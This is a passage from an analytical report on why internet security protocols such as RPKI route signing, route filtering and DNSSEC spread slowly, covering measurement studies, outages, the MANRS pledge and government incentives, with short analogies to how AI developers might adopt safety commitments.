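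The study counted an organisation as aware of RPKI if a ROA had covered at least one of its blocks in the previous 12 months. This is a crude measure, because an organisation that studied RPKI and decided against it is counted the same way as one that has never heard of it.

In early 2025, 49.3% of the organisations that hold addresses directly from a registry had published at least one ROA, and 44.9% had covered all their addresses. About nine in ten of those that started had therefore finished, which suggests that most organisations find starting harder than finishing.

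In April 2025, ROAs covered almost 80% of routed IPv4 addresses in RIPE NCC's region, nearly 60% in Latin America, about 40% in both North America and the Asia-Pacific, and almost 35% in Africa. Gouda and colleagues suspect that training and easier tools helped the two leading regions, but they did not test this.

Network size also mattered, but the direction varied by region. The researchers compared the largest 1% of networks with the rest by the share that had ROAs for at least half of their addresses. The large networks were ahead in Europe, Latin America and North America. Smaller ones were ahead in the Asia-Pacific, mainly because large networks such as China Mobile and China Unicom had signed so little of their address space, and in Africa, where a governance crisis at the regional registry has caused long delays.

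The differences between sectors were just as large:

| Type of network | IPv4 blocks with a ROA | IPv4 addresses with a ROA |
|---|---|---|
| Internet providers | 79% | 56% |
| Server hosting | 74% | 89% |
| Mobile carriers | 37% | 51% |
| Academic | 27% | 27% |
| Government | 21% | 23% |

Gouda and colleagues point out that universities and government bodies seldom attend the meetings where engineers discuss RPKI, and have less access to training. That fits the engineers' view, but these bodies also have no paying internet customers to lose after a hijack, so they may gain less from signing. Internet providers had signed 79% of their blocks but only 56% of their addresses, so their unsigned blocks must have been much larger on average than the signed ones.

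### Why a large provider has to ask its customers first

Large address blocks are harder to sign because other companies often use parts of them. Suppose a provider holds a /16, which contains 65,536 addresses, and has assigned a /24 within it to a customer that runs its own network. The provider announces the /16 and the customer announces the /24. Neither route has a ROA, so routers accept both.

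Now the provider publishes a ROA for the /16 that names only its own network. The ROA also covers the customer's /24, which a different network originates, so the customer's route becomes invalid and every network that filters invalid routes drops it. Traffic for the customer then follows the /16 to the provider. If the customer's line to that provider is down, or the customer now buys its connection elsewhere, the traffic may never arrive.

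To avoid this, the provider has to work in a particular order:

1. Confirm that it has the authority to sign. Normally only the organisation that received the block directly from a registry can do so.
2. List every smaller block that anyone announces from inside the large one.
3. Find out which networks may announce each of these, including any that a customer uses only in emergencies, such as a company that absorbs floods of hostile traffic.
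4. Sign the smallest blocks first and the large block last.

Public routing data helps with the second step but can miss the emergency arrangements in the third. Some contracts also require the customer to request the ROA, even though the provider publishes it. Operators of Tier-1 networks confirmed to Gouda and colleagues that coordinating with customers had slowed them considerably. Several Tier-1 networks went from low to high coverage within months, while others, which had assigned much of their address space to customers, were still well below 20% in April 2025.

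Some networks also lose coverage. The study shows five that had covered much or all of their address space, in some cases for years, before coverage fell to a very low level. It did not determine why. The operators may have withdrawn their ROAs on purpose or let them expire. An expired ROA is easy to overlook because the route usually returns to "not found" and traffic continues to flow.

### Registry contracts and business secrets

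Some obstacles are legal. In North America, organisations that received addresses before the regional registry, ARIN, existed must sign an agreement with it before they can publish ROAs through its system. Africa's registry first requires a separate digital certificate. Gouda and colleagues found that 27.2% of unsigned IPv4 blocks belonged to holders who had not activated RPKI for them. Many of the largest of these blocks belonged to American federal bodies, including the Department of Defense, that had not signed ARIN's agreement. But paperwork cannot be the only obstacle, since 16.6% of unsigned blocks belonged to organisations that had signed an agreement with ARIN but not activated RPKI.

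Business secrecy was another concern in the early years. Wählisch, Maennel and colleagues (2015), in *RiPKI*, examined 199 networks run by 16 content delivery companies, which keep copies of websites close to users. They found RPKI entries for four address blocks, all held by one company. Operators said they saw little need for RPKI or lacked the staff and expertise, and several also worried that ROAs would reveal their business relationships.

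Wählisch and colleagues give the example of two content delivery companies that secretly agree to back each other up. Each must authorise the other in a public record before any emergency, whereas ordinary routing data would reveal the arrangement only once they used it. The worry is reasonable, but it does not seem to have been decisive. Amazon had no ROAs in 2015 but had signed some of its addresses by 2022, and hosting companies now have a larger share of their addresses covered than any other sector in the table.

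### What can go wrong with filtering

In September 2024 the White House described RPKI as mature and ready to use. Schulmann, Vogel and Waidner (2024), in *RPKI*, disagreed. They counted at least 53 published vulnerabilities in RPKI software, 42 of which an attacker could use to crash a validator, the software that checks ROAs for a network's routers. Each of the main programs had between one and five active maintainers. They also set up a server and logged which validators contacted it, and found that 41.2% were running versions with a severe flaw that had been public for more than a year.

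The programs also differed in which records they accepted as valid. Amazon's certificates included a name field that the standard neither required nor prohibited. Three of the four main validators ignored the field, but the fourth, Fort, rejected the certificates, so networks that used Fort lost protection for more than 6,000 Amazon blocks.

Most of these failures remove protection without interrupting service. If a validator crashes, routers eventually go back to accepting every route, as they did before the network began filtering. Some flaws are more serious, including one in Fort that could let an attacker run code inside the operator's network.

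Operators worry more about losing contact with legitimate destinations whose owners have published a wrong ROA. Schulmann and colleagues call this risk one of the main obstacles to filtering. It should be a smaller obstacle now that nearly all Tier-1 networks filter, because a wrong ROA already cuts its owner off from much of the internet and gives the owner a strong reason to correct it quickly. But filtering is still much rarer than signing, so fear of losing traffic is probably not the whole explanation.

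### Keeping a domain name signed

Mistakes with DNSSEC do more damage. Broken signatures make a domain unreachable for every user whose resolver validates them, even though those users could reach the domain normally if it had never been signed.

*When DNSSEC goes wrong*, by the Cloudflare engineers Neuteboom, Elmerot and Worsley, explains that operators usually manage two kinds of key. The first signs the domain's records. The second signs the first key, and the parent domain publishes the second key's fingerprint. To replace the second key, the operator also has to change the fingerprint at the parent, while resolvers still hold copies of the old records. If the operator removes the old key too early, validating resolvers treat genuine answers as forgeries.

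Updating the fingerprint is often manual work. Many owners buy a name from one company, the registrar, and pay another to run the name's servers. They must then copy key data from one company's website to the other's, according to *DNSSEC Delegation Signer (DS) Record Automation* (2026), a report by SSAC, the security committee of ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system. Some registrars require a single line of text, some require several separate fields, and some have no form at all. The committee cites a 2017 study by Taejoong Chung and colleagues in which 40% of attempts to deploy DNSSEC at one large DNS company failed.

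Even specialists make mistakes. Slack, the workplace messaging company, had worked on DNSSEC for four months when it tried to sign slack.com in September 2021, partly to meet a US government standard for cloud services. It had already signed its other public domains without trouble. Slack's *The Case of the Recursive Resolvers* describes two attempts that the team abandoned early. On 30 September the engineers signed the domain again, waited three hours and had the fingerprint published, and all their tests passed.

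Soon afterwards, some users could not reach app.slack.com because of a bug in Amazon's DNS service. The service returned incomplete signed replies for wildcard records, which cover every name under a domain that has no record of its own. When a device looked up an IPv6 address, which Slack did not have, some resolvers treated the reply as proof that no IPv4 address existed either. The domains Slack had signed earlier contained no wildcards, so the bug had not shown up.

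The engineers did not know this yet. They withdrew the fingerprint and, when the problem continued for nearly an hour, stopped signing, which made the outage much worse. Experts had advised them that resolvers never store the fingerprint, but .com's settings have resolvers keep it for 24 hours. Resolvers with a stored copy still required signatures that no longer existed, so lookups for slack.com failed. Signing again would not have helped, because Amazon's system would have created a different key. Slack asked internet providers to delete their stored copies and waited for the rest to expire. The outage, which involved no attacker, lasted 24 hours and affected fewer than 1% of online users.

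An error higher in the hierarchy affects far more names. On 5 May 2026, during a routine key change at DENIC, which runs Germany's .de domain, faulty in-house software made most of its signatures invalid. DENIC's *Final Report* says this disrupted access to .de names for about three hours. The fault even affected names whose owners had never signed them, but only for users behind validating resolvers. Cloudflare eventually stopped validating .de names on its public resolver. According to Neuteboom and colleagues, Cloudflare's staff reasoned that any user would prefer an unchecked answer to an error.

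### Why some providers switched validation off

Such failures give internet providers a reason not to validate. APNIC's *Network protocols and their use* (2019) describes what happened when a large American provider first switched validation on. A problem with nasa.gov's keys made the domain unreachable for the provider's customers during a period of high public interest in NASA. NASA had made the mistake, but it affected only users of validating resolvers. The provider had to choose between switching validation off again and maintaining a list of exceptions by hand.

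Some providers have since been turning off DNSSEC validation. Geoff Huston, chief scientist at APNIC, lists several in *Some DNSSEC Measurements*, a 2025 presentation. At Altibox in Norway, 4% of users still used validating resolvers, and at Telkom in South Africa, 7% did. By contrast, the figure was 98% at Telenor, another Norwegian provider. Huston concludes that some providers see no clear case for validation.

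He also doubts that signing is worthwhile for the most popular names. Their operators appear to worry more about causing an outage than about an attack on their DNS records. Their websites already have certificates, which browsers check before they show a page, so a forged DNS answer is often not enough to impersonate the site. (Certificates are not a complete substitute, since the companies that issue them often use the DNS to check who controls a name.)

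A calculation with invented figures shows why wider validation would not necessarily change these operators' minds. Suppose that a successful forgery and a self-inflicted outage would each cost an owner $1 million if they affected all users. The yearly chance is 0.1% for the forgery and 0.5% for the outage. Signing protects only users behind validating resolvers, and a signing mistake harms only those same users. If 36% of users validate, the expected yearly effects are:

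- protection gained: 0.36 × 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $360
- outages caused: 0.36 × 0.005 × $1,000,000 = $1,800

If everyone validated, the protection would be worth $1,000 and the outages would cost $5,000, so the owner would be even worse off. Each additional user of the protection makes signing less attractive here, whereas in the critical-mass formula each one makes it more attractive. Only a lower error rate can help. If better tools reduced the chance of an outage to 0.05%, its expected cost at 36% validation would fall to $180, and signing would be worthwhile.

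### Automation and the wait for ICANN

Engineers have built such tools. The company that runs a domain's servers publishes the new fingerprint inside the domain and signs it with the current key. The registry that runs the parent domain checks the signature and updates its own record, so the owner doesn't have to copy anything. A newly signed domain has no trusted key yet, so the company also publishes the fingerprint under the names of its own servers, which DNSSEC already protects. The registry can check for changes regularly or wait for a notification.

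About ten country domains use some version of this system, including those of Switzerland, Sweden and the Czech Republic. The registries for .com and the other generic domains need ICANN's approval first, and APNIC reports that small differences between the national systems had delayed this. In July 2026 the IETF published common rules in Sheng and Thomassen's *Operational Recommendations for DNSSEC Delegation Signer (DS) Automation*. The next month ICANN's security committee asked ICANN to support registries that want to automate, for example by fast-tracking their approval.

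The new rules also address the problem that prolonged Slack's outage. They recommend that resolvers keep a recently changed fingerprint for only 5 to 15 minutes. If resolvers had followed that recommendation, they would have stopped expecting Slack's signatures within 15 minutes.

### Whether easier tools close the gap

If difficulty were the whole explanation, the routes and names that are easy to sign should have signatures by now. Many do not. Gouda and colleagues classed an unsigned block as ready if its holder had activated RPKI, nobody announced a smaller block inside it, and no customer had been assigned the addresses. In April 2025, 47.4% of unsigned IPv4 blocks and 71.2% of unsigned IPv6 blocks met these conditions. About a fifth of all unsigned IPv4 blocks were ready and also belonged to organisations that had used ROAs in the past year, so neither ignorance nor shared addresses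 can easily account for them. (The researchers could see only public routing data, so private arrangements may make some of these blocks harder to sign than they look.)

A lack of skill at small organisations is not the main problem either. About 28,000 organisations with a single IPv4 block each held only 5.2% of the ready blocks, while 76 organisations held 40%. If the ten largest holders signed their ready blocks, worldwide IPv4 coverage would rise from 57.3% to 61.2%. In IPv6, the ten largest could add about 12 percentage points.

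Three of the ten largest IPv4 entries were Chinese: two for China Mobile and one for the country's education and research network. The technical work can't have become much easier during the three months of China's signing surge in 2026, so the earlier delay was probably due to the lack of a decision to do it.

The evidence on domain names is similar. Misell, Steurer and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Deployment of DNSSEC Bootstrapping Using Authenticated Signals*, scanned 287.6 million domains and found that 5.5% had working DNSSEC and about 93% had no signatures. Only about 303,000, or 0.1%, lacked just the fingerprint in the parent zone, so automating that step would add few domains immediately.

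Adoption depended much more on what the DNS company did by default. At OVH and Google Domains, which switched DNSSEC on for their customers, about 44% and 45% of domains had working signatures, compared with 2.9% at Cloudflare and 0.2% at GoDaddy. Seven of the 20 largest companies did not offer DNSSEC at all. The protocol is equally complicated everywhere, but OVH handles it for its customers. This supports the engineers' claim that effort deters people, but does not explain why so few companies take on that effort for their customers.

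APNIC hopes automation will spread DNSSEC the way Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates automatically, spread secure websites. But website owners had been buying certificates for years before free ones appeared, so Let's Encrypt lowered the price of something people already wanted. Demand for DNSSEC has been much weaker, and adoption has grown only slowly even as the tools have improved.

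By analogy, AI developers would be slow to carry out safety promises that are vague or burdensome, since staff can't easily tell when they have kept a vague promise and a burdensome one may delay a product. Precise promises that take little work, such as publishing test results in a fixed format, should spread more easily, as long as someone at each company has a reason to adopt them.

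## The view that a few large companies decide the pace

Gouda and colleagues estimated that ten organisations could raise IPv4 coverage by about four percentage points by signing address blocks that are ready to be signed. A few large networks also connect most of the others, and a few companies make the popular browsers. Some researchers conclude that security practices spread when companies like these adopt them and make others follow.

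A few large companies can set the pace in two ways. They can lead by example, adopting a practice and leaving rivals to decide whether they can compete without it. They can also act as gatekeepers, refusing to deal with anyone who lacks the practice or making it inconvenient to go without. The best-known argument for this view relies on example and competition, but the internet's clearest success came from gatekeeping.

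### How competition for traffic could spread path signatures

In *Let the Market Drive Deployment*, Gill, Schapira and Goldberg (2011) sought to spread signatures on the whole path, the kind of protection that BGPsec later standardised. They assumed that networks would not adopt signatures for the sake of security. But internet providers care about revenue, and many charge customers according to traffic. The researchers therefore proposed steering traffic towards networks that adopt signatures. When a router has two routes that are equally good on business grounds and equally long, it should pick the one on which every network has adopted them.

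In Gill and colleagues' simulation, Sprint, a Tier-1 network that has already adopted signatures, can reach a certain small network through either of two providers, A and B. At first A wins the tie-break and carries the traffic. B then adopts signatures and equips the small network, which is a customer of both providers, to use them. Sprint now has one fully signed route, so its traffic moves to B. By the fourth round, A has lost so much traffic to rivals like B that it adopts signatures too. They counted more than 6,500 such contests on their map of the internet.

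Each provider in the model compares the customer traffic it carries now, *U*, with the traffic *U′* it would carry if it switched and nobody else did. It switches if

*U′* > (1 + *θ*)*U*

where *θ* stands for the cost of adoption as a share of what the provider earns from customer traffic. With *θ* at 5%, a provider that carries 1,000 units needs to expect more than 1,050. A provider that adopts also gives a light version to those of its customers that have no customers themselves. The light version signs the customer's own announcements and checks nobody else's. Most networks are of this kind, so the assumption does a lot of the work.

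The main run began with ten early adopters on a map of about 36,000 networks. Five were the Tier-1 networks with the most connections (Sprint, Verizon, AT&T, Level 3 and Cogent), and five were companies that send out much of the internet's content (Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Akamai and Limelight). In the first round, 548 providers and their customers adopted, more than 5,000 networks in all. When adoption stopped after about 30 rounds, it had reached 85% of all networks and 80% of the roughly 6,000 providers. About 65% of paths were signed from end to end.

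Only 8% of providers finished more than 5% ahead. Provider A's traffic jumped to more than 125% of its starting level when it adopted, then fell back as others caught up. Providers that never adopted lost 13% of their traffic on average, and most late adopters were trying to get back to their starting level.

### What the simulation depends on

The cost of adoption matters most. When *θ* was below 5%, about 85% of networks adopted with almost any set of early adopters. Starting with only the five content companies had about the same effect as starting with no early adopters. From 10% upwards, the choice of early adopters became important, and the five best-connected networks led to more adoption than 200 networks picked at random. At 50%, even starting with the 200 best-connected networks led to adoption by only 53% of the internet. Competition contributed very little to that result, because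 about 96% of the networks that adopted were small customers whose providers had installed the light version for them, much as OVH does with DNSSEC.

In the simulation, adoption spread with surprisingly little competition when costs were low. Only about a fifth of routing choices involved a tie, and adoption still spread when security affected 3.5% of decisions. But using security only to break ties ranks it third, after cost and path length. Lychev and colleagues later calculated that, under this ranking, path signatures could protect at most 15 percentage points more of the internet, so the market might have spread a technology that added little protection.

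A provider that has adopted signatures can also have a reason to switch them off if it earns money on traffic that its customers send into its network. In one simulated case, an Indian carrier that had adopted signatures received Akamai's traffic through NTT, which the carrier had to pay. If the carrier switched signatures off, Akamai would lose its signed route and choose one through a customer that paid the carrier. At least 10% of providers could have a reason to switch off signatures for at least one destination.

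Network operators disputed the simulation's economics. In *Do Not Complicate Routing Security with Voodoo Economics*, a message to NANOG's mailing list, Bush (2011) argued that traffic between providers often costs more to carry than it earns. He wrote that the few providers that had manipulated routing had usually tried to shed traffic rather than steal it. He expected concern about security to drive adoption and thought the largest obstacle was fear of giving the regional registries power over routing. He also disputed the simulation's assumption that providers always prefer routes through their customers, but operators on the list contradicted him from their own experience.

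The researchers replied in the same discussion that revenue was one motive among several, and that the others, such as security or regulation, could only help. This does not answer Bush's main point, because if extra traffic loses money, the revenue motive discourages adoption.

Nobody has tested the proposal in practice, because hardly any network has deployed path signatures. The proposal also cannot explain the spread of route filtering. A filtering network normally drops invalid routes and treats the rest alike, so filtering does not bring it more traffic from its neighbours.

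### Where filtering does the most good

Hlavacek, Shulman and colleagues (2023), in *Keep Your Friends Close, but Your Routeservers Closer*, suggest a simpler commercial motive for filtering. A provider loses traffic, and the payment for it, when someone hijacks a customer's addresses. To find out which networks filter, the researchers announced the same two blocks of addresses from two networks of their own in June 2022. They published ROAs that made each network the rightful origin of one block and the hijacker of the other. They then traced the routes that traffic took from small measuring devices around the world, swapped the ROAs and repeated the test.

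Traffic can reach the right place because another network along the way filters, so the researchers looked for the network where the paths to the two blocks separated. If paths repeatedly separated at the same network, that network was probably filtering. If a network's paths always ran through others that filtered, the researchers counted that network as protected by the others.

Of 2,325 networks, about 24% filtered strictly, and more than 27% filtered at least in part. Another 12% were protected only by other networks' filtering, 43% did not filter, and the rest gave no clear evidence. These figures depend on the method used. Rodday and colleagues found 0.6% in 2021, using a rule that discarded many of the paths on which filtering occurred. In addition, most of the measuring devices are in Europe, where filtering is more common.

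Nine of the 15 Tier-1 networks filtered, and four showed no sign of it. Filtering was generally more common among large networks and providers than among networks without customers, which Hlavacek and colleagues attribute to the prospect of lost revenue. Du, Testart and colleagues (2022), however, argue in *Mind Your MANRS* that the harm from a hijack falls more often on a provider's customer than on the provider. Large providers also have more engineers, so their higher rate of filtering does not show which view of the incentives is right.

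Hlavacek and colleagues also studied exchange points, where many networks connect to one another. Many exchanges run a route server, which passes announcements among the members, and the route servers at the largest exchanges drop invalid ones. But members can also exchange routes directly, bypassing this filter. At the five largest exchanges in the study, an average direct session carried 3.4 times as many paths as a session through the route server. Between 27% and 40% of the paths that crossed those five exchanges followed a false route.

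The researchers then drew a map of the networks and links in their traces and removed the links that a false route could not use:

| Filtering on the map | Links left | Networks in the largest connected part | Average distance to the farthest reachable network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,810 | 2,156 | 9.5 steps |
| Only at route servers | 3,173 | 2,110 | 9.3 steps |
| At all filtering networks | 1,974 | 1,315 | 5.8 steps |

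Tier-1 networks that filtered accounted for 580 of the links and about 1.1 steps, or 30%, of the fall in distance. Route servers accounted for at most 637 links but only 0.2 steps. False routes need Tier-1 networks to travel between continents, but they can usually get around an exchange that blocks them. Even so, a false route could spread among 61% of the networks on the map.

This is good evidence that a few large networks determine how far a hijack travels, but it leaves open whether they also determine how quickly other networks adopt security protocols.

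### Examples that rivals could ignore

AT&T announced in February 2019 that it was dropping invalid routes from its peers, the networks it exchanges traffic with as an equal. Three years later, several Tier-1 networks still had not followed. IPinfo's *RPKI Adoption Is Accelerating* reports that the Tier-1 network Sparkle began rejecting invalid routes only in February 2026, after others such as Deutsche Telekom and Bell Canada.

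Public embarrassment may have led Sparkle to finish its filtering sooner, though the work had begun before the publicity. In January 2026 a newsletter about a routing incident in Venezuela pointed out that a public list had marked Sparkle "unsafe" because its filtering was incomplete. This filtering would not have stopped the incident, which was a route leak. Sparkle completed the filtering by 3 February, according to sysdesign-wiki, a site that summarises engineering articles.

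Hlavacek and colleagues compared their results with APNIC's and found that two of the leaders, the Tier-1 networks Zayo and Sprint, had announced filtering but still let some invalid routes through. The two networks probably exempted their own customers' announcements. Such an exemption leaves open the kind of path the 2008 YouTube hijack took, from Pakistan Telecom to its provider, PCCW. A gatekeeper would have imposed the check on its customers first.

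Tier-1 networks that filter reject routes with a wrong ROA, but not routes with no ROA. Their filtering therefore makes signing a ROA more useful, but not compulsory.

### Companies that can refuse

Cloud companies go further with some customers. Amazon, for example, lets customers use their own addresses in its cloud, but requires a ROA authorising its network before it announces them. A customer that wants the service has to sign one, whatever other networks do. The condition covers only customers' own addresses, so it reaches a small part of the internet. Cloud companies ask less of the networks they only exchange traffic with. Du and colleagues note that some check announcements against older, less reliable route registries, and a network can pass that check without a ROA.

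Google has led by example by validating DNSSEC signatures on its public resolver since 2013. The resolver has enough users to raise the worldwide validation rate by itself. But like every validating resolver, it also answers queries for unsigned names, so their owners had no more reason to sign than before. Google could not easily have refused those queries, because users would have left a resolver that could not find most domain names.

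Browser makers were better placed to get websites to use encryption. Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates in late 2015, which removed the price and most of the work. From July 2018, Google's Chrome labelled every unencrypted page "Not secure". The page still opened, so users had no reason to abandon the browser, but a shop or a bank could hardly leave such a label in place. According to Let's Encrypt, the share of page loads that used encryption rose from 58% in June 2017 to 81% in early 2020. The share was already growing before the label appeared, so free certificates also contributed to the rise.

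Browser makers also police the companies that issue certificates, as *Trust Zones* (Clark and claffy, 2020) describes. A group led by Google set up public logs in which issuers must record each certificate, so that an issuer can no longer produce a false one in secret. Browser makers have also removed many issuers from their lists of trusted companies. Visitors to a site with a certificate from a removed issuer see a warning, so the issuer's certificates lose most of their value. The logs and lists have not eliminated misconduct or error, and Clark and claffy cite a count of 379 incidents between 2008 and 2019. They also note that it is unclear how an issuer could appeal.

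The browser makers could see who was misbehaving, and Google could see through its resolver which names were unsigned, but only the browser makers could impose a penalty without doing themselves much harm.

### MANRS, a pledge among competitors

The internet's closest counterpart to an AI safety pledge is MANRS, the Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security. Network operators started it in 2014 with the Internet Society as host, and the Global Cyber Alliance, another non-profit, took over its secretariat in January 2024. Members voluntarily and publicly commit to practices that mainly protect other people's networks. More than 1,200 networks take part, according to *MANRS+* by SIDN Labs, the research arm of the Dutch domain registry. That is about 1.5% of all networks, but networks differ in size. Outreach in Brazil added 90 small networks in 2020 and barely changed the share of addresses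 covered, while China Telecom alone added 4% of the internet's routed IPv4 addresses.

An internet provider that joins promises to stop false announcements by its customers, keep its contact details current and register its own routes, either with ROAs or in the older registries. At least 90% of its routes must match a record. Cloud and content companies have had a stricter programme since 2020, which requires 100%. It also requires them to block packets with forged sender addresses, which is optional for providers, and to encourage the networks they connect with to join.

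Du and colleagues checked these promises against public routing data from May 2022. About 95% of provider networks met the registration rule, as did 18 of the 21 cloud and content networks. The filtering rule has no numerical threshold for providers, so the researchers counted a network as compliant only if it passed on no customer routes that conflicted with the records. On that test 83% of members complied. The figure flatters them, because 359 of the 794 networks passed on no routes at all and so could not fail. The rest did as follows:

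| Size of member network | Networks that passed on customer routes | Of these, fully compliant |
|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 2 customers) | 104 | 101 (97%) |
| Medium (3 to 180 customers) | 307 | 200 (65%) |
| Large (more than 180 customers) | 24 | 0 |

Among member networks with something to filter, 69% complied fully, but none of the large ones did. The large members came fairly close. At the median large member, 2.5% of the customer routes it passed on conflicted with the records. The share was under 15% at the worst large member, compared with 41% at the worst large non-member. Du (2023) reported in *Studying Conformance of MANRS Members* that 85% of members met both the filtering and the registration rules in November 2022.

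Members had signed more of their address space than non-members, with ROAs covering 58% of it compared with 30%. Much of that lead came from Amazon, Cloudflare and other large companies in the cloud programme, so part of it may reflect which companies joined rather than any effect of joining. The difference in filtering was smaller, and medium-sized members were no less likely than non-members of similar size to pass on routes that RPKI marks invalid.

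The pledge also lets a company choose which of its networks to enrol, and 117 organisations announced addresses from networks they had left out, eight of them only from such networks. At the time of the study, the Internet Society sent members private monthly reports on their compliance and did not publish individual failures. These reports had limited effect. Over 12 weekly checks in early 2022, 46 provider networks broke the registration rule at least once, and 35 of them broke it in all 12.

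Du and colleagues then contacted six organisations that had fallen short, and five replied. Three read the monthly reports but wanted more usable detail, and the contacts at the other two had never heard of the reports. Two of the five said they had found the cause and would correct it, and the researchers later confirmed the corrections.

MANRS members' record was worst on blocking forged sender addresses. In 2019 Luckie and colleagues found no evidence that members were more likely than other networks to do this. Clark and claffy explain that testing for it has to be done from inside the network, whereas anyone can look up a ROA. Blocking forged addresses also costs the network money and protects only others. Either reason could explain the result, or it could be that most members had never strictly promised to block them.

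### How to give such a pledge more force

Clark and claffy propose that groups like MANRS become "zones of trust", which have clear rules, measure whether members obey them, and deal with those who don't. Members would agree to host measuring equipment where outsiders cannot otherwise check. The zone would also limit the harm that outsiders can do, so that membership brings a benefit only members get.

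For routing, Clark and claffy suggest a rule called recursive MANRS. Each member keeps a list of which of its customers are also members. It accepts announcements from those customers because they have promised to check their own customers. It treats announcements from any other customer as suspect, and uses a route to the same origin that is not suspect if it has one, even if the path is longer. This would catch many forged paths that origin checks miss, without the public database that ASPA needs. It would also give outsiders a commercial reason to join, since members would choose other members' routes over theirs. In effect, the members would together act as gatekeepers, even though each might be too small to do so alone. Clark and claffy accept that a dominant company may have to start such a zone, and warn that it must not write the rules for its own benefit.

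Parts of this are under way. SIDN Labs has tested a prototype for MANRS+, a stricter tier of membership that relies on measurement. Its test report covers four controls, including route filtering and checks on customers' announcements. It is difficult to distinguish a network that filters routes itself from one whose provider does the filtering. *RoVista+*, a measurement project presented in 2026, sends a test ROA to a single copy of the checking software and records which networks lose contact with a test address. Those networks probably filter for themselves, using that copy. The method still has trouble with networks that have only one provider.

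### The years of waiting

If large companies set the pace, that pace has been slow. The rule for checking announcements dates from January 2013, and Sparkle finished its rollout 13 years later. China Mobile still had large blocks ready to sign in 2025. Size may cause delay, because a large network has more customers whose routes it might break. Two operators told Du and colleagues that complicated business relationships and outdated equipment made the MANRS rules hard to meet. The view explains what happens after a large company adopts a protocol, but explaining when one will adopt it also requires the other accounts.

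Smaller networks have not followed very closely either. Nearly all Tier-1 networks filter, but filtering is still uncommon among smaller ones, a pattern that free riding would also produce. In defense of the view, filtering by Tier-1 networks does make their customers safer from hijacks that cross continents, but only because other networks' traffic passes through them. A company that merely sets a good example does not protect other companies' customers.

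By analogy, a leading AI developer's safety practices would spread to its rivals mainly when they are easy to copy or when developers without them lose customers, and a shared pledge would hold best where outsiders can check it. For the practices to spread faster and more completely, a company that developers depend on, such as a cloud provider or a large customer, would have to refuse to do business with developers that lack them.

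## The view that governments have to require or pay for adoption

Most internet providers will connect customers who haven't signed their routes. The US Federal Communications Commission's proposal *Reporting on Border Gateway Protocol Risk Mitigation Progress; Secure Internet Routing* (2024) gives the providers' reason, which is that a customer who dislikes a signing requirement can move to a rival without one. A single provider that requires signing risks losing business, but customers would gain nothing by switching if every provider had to require it. Supporters of government action conclude that a public authority should impose the requirement on all providers at once.

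People who hold this view also argue that providers have too little reason to act on their own. The White House Office of the National Cyber Director wrote in its *Roadmap to Enhancing Internet Routing Security* (September 2024) that the operators who would have to do the work often don't bear the cost of a hijack directly, and that the work brings no obvious advantage over competitors. In the earlier free-riding example, a payment or an order could raise filtering from the voluntary level to the level with the lowest average cost, but the example doesn't support forcing every network to filter.

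A government can pay companies to adopt a security protocol, buy only from companies that have adopted it, require companies to report their progress, or order them to adopt it. All four approaches have been tried in internet security, though a private registry made the best-known payments.

### Paying registrars to sign names

SIDN, the registry for the Dutch domain .nl, reported in *None of the biggest internet services are DNSSEC-enabled* that about 62% of .nl names had DNSSEC signatures in September 2024, compared with about 5% of .com names. APNIC Labs attributes the high Dutch rate to incentives, including financial ones.

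Registrars received the money as a discount on the fee they owe SIDN for each signed name. Owners received nothing directly. This made sense because a registrar that also runs its customers' name servers can sign all their names with one automated system. Suppose, with invented figures, that the discount is €0.25 per name per year and the system costs €80,000 to build and €10,000 a year to run. A registrar with 200,000 names saves €50,000 a year in fees, or €40,000 after running costs, and recovers its investment in two years. A registrar with 2,000 names saves €500 a year and probably won't sign them unless it can rent another company's system. A discount of €0.25 a year would hardly get the attention of someone who owns a single name.

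SIDN could also easily check what it was paying for, because it publishes the key fingerprints for .nl names. A government that wanted to pay networks for filtering would have no such record.

Registrars that sell names under several endings provide a better test of whether the money mattered. Chung and colleagues, in their 2017 study of DNSSEC, found that some registrars signed customers' names under .nl or under Sweden's .se, where the registry offered a similar discount, but not under .com. The same company had the same engineers in both cases, so lack of skill can't explain the difference. (Dutch public bodies also had to adopt DNSSEC or explain why they hadn't, but they own a tiny share of .nl names.)

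Adoption can grow for reasons other than payment. More than half of Czech and Norwegian domain names are also signed, and APNIC Labs does not attribute those rates to payment. The number of signed .com names rose from 1.5 million at the start of 2020 to about 7 million in 2023 without a government order, though that was still a small share of all .com names.

The Dutch discount also did not lead the most popular domains to adopt signatures. SIDN lists 15 of the world's most popular domains, including google.com, wikipedia.org and netflix.com, and none has them. A few cents per name is not enough to persuade a company that has a handful of very valuable names and fears an outage.

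The effect may be large for ordinary Dutch names, though. In October 2024, validating resolvers sent about 61% of queries for .nl names. If the roughly 62% of .nl names that were signed received a proportionate share of those queries, about 38% of .nl lookups (0.62 × 0.61) were both for signed names and validated. The true figure is lower if the busiest names are less likely to be signed, but the highest estimate for the internet as a whole was only about 4%.

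### Buying only from providers that sign and filter

A government can also act as a large customer. In *The Politics of Internet Security*, a report for the Atlantic Council think tank, Sherman (2020) recommended that the US government add routing and naming security to its purchasing rules. He wanted the rules to target companies with outsized influence over the internet's infrastructure.

The White House roadmap took up this idea four years later in nonbinding recommendations. It recommended that the government's internet providers filter routes on the connections they sell to agencies, and that broadband projects with federal grants include routing security. It also recommended that agencies sign their own routes and that the budget office track their progress.

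An executive order of 16 January 2025 turned some of them into instructions. The order gave officials 120 days to propose contract language that would require agencies' internet providers to sign and filter (Federal Register, 2025). The council that writes federal purchasing rules then had 270 days to review the proposal, so the review could run until February 2026 even if everyone met the deadlines. Until the rules changed, the order only encouraged agencies to put such terms in their own contracts.

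Government purchasing rules can affect systems well beyond the government's own. Slack signed its domain partly to meet a federal standard for cloud services, although most of its users had no connection to the government. A provider that starts filtering for one agency may find it simplest to filter for all its customers. But providers that sell little to the government can ignore its terms.

### Asking for reports

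The FCC's June 2024 proposal relied mainly on disclosure. Every company that sells broadband to the general public would have had to write a plan for signing and filtering its routes and update it every year. Nine large companies, including AT&T, Comcast and Verizon, would have filed their plans confidentially with the FCC. They would also have submitted quarterly data showing which of their routes had a ROA, and the FCC would have published the data by company. Any of the nine with ROAs for at least 90% of the routes it controlled could have stopped filing plans.

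The FCC did not propose a deadline for signing or filtering. It wrote that it wanted to avoid such duties but might set deadlines later if progress was too slow. It also asked for comments on stronger measures. One would give Tier-1 networks one year to start filtering and the next tier of providers two years. Others would require providers to deny new contracts to customers that had no plan to sign, or to take back leased addresses from customers that refused.

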